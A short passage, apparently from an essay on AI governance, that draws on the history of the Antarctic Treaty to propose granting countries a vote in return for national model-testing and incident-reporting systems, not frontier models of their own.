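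A small group could also begin and admit others later. In 1959 twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military activity on the continent and let them inspect one another's bases. Other states could join, and could gain a vote on decisions by doing substantial research there. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the UN against the treaty, which it saw as a rich countries' club. India, Brazil and China gained votes that decade, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. For AI, the condition for a vote could be a national system for testing models and reporting incidents, which a country the size of Barbados could share with its neighbours. It could not be a frontier model of one's own, since that would reward countries for joining the race.
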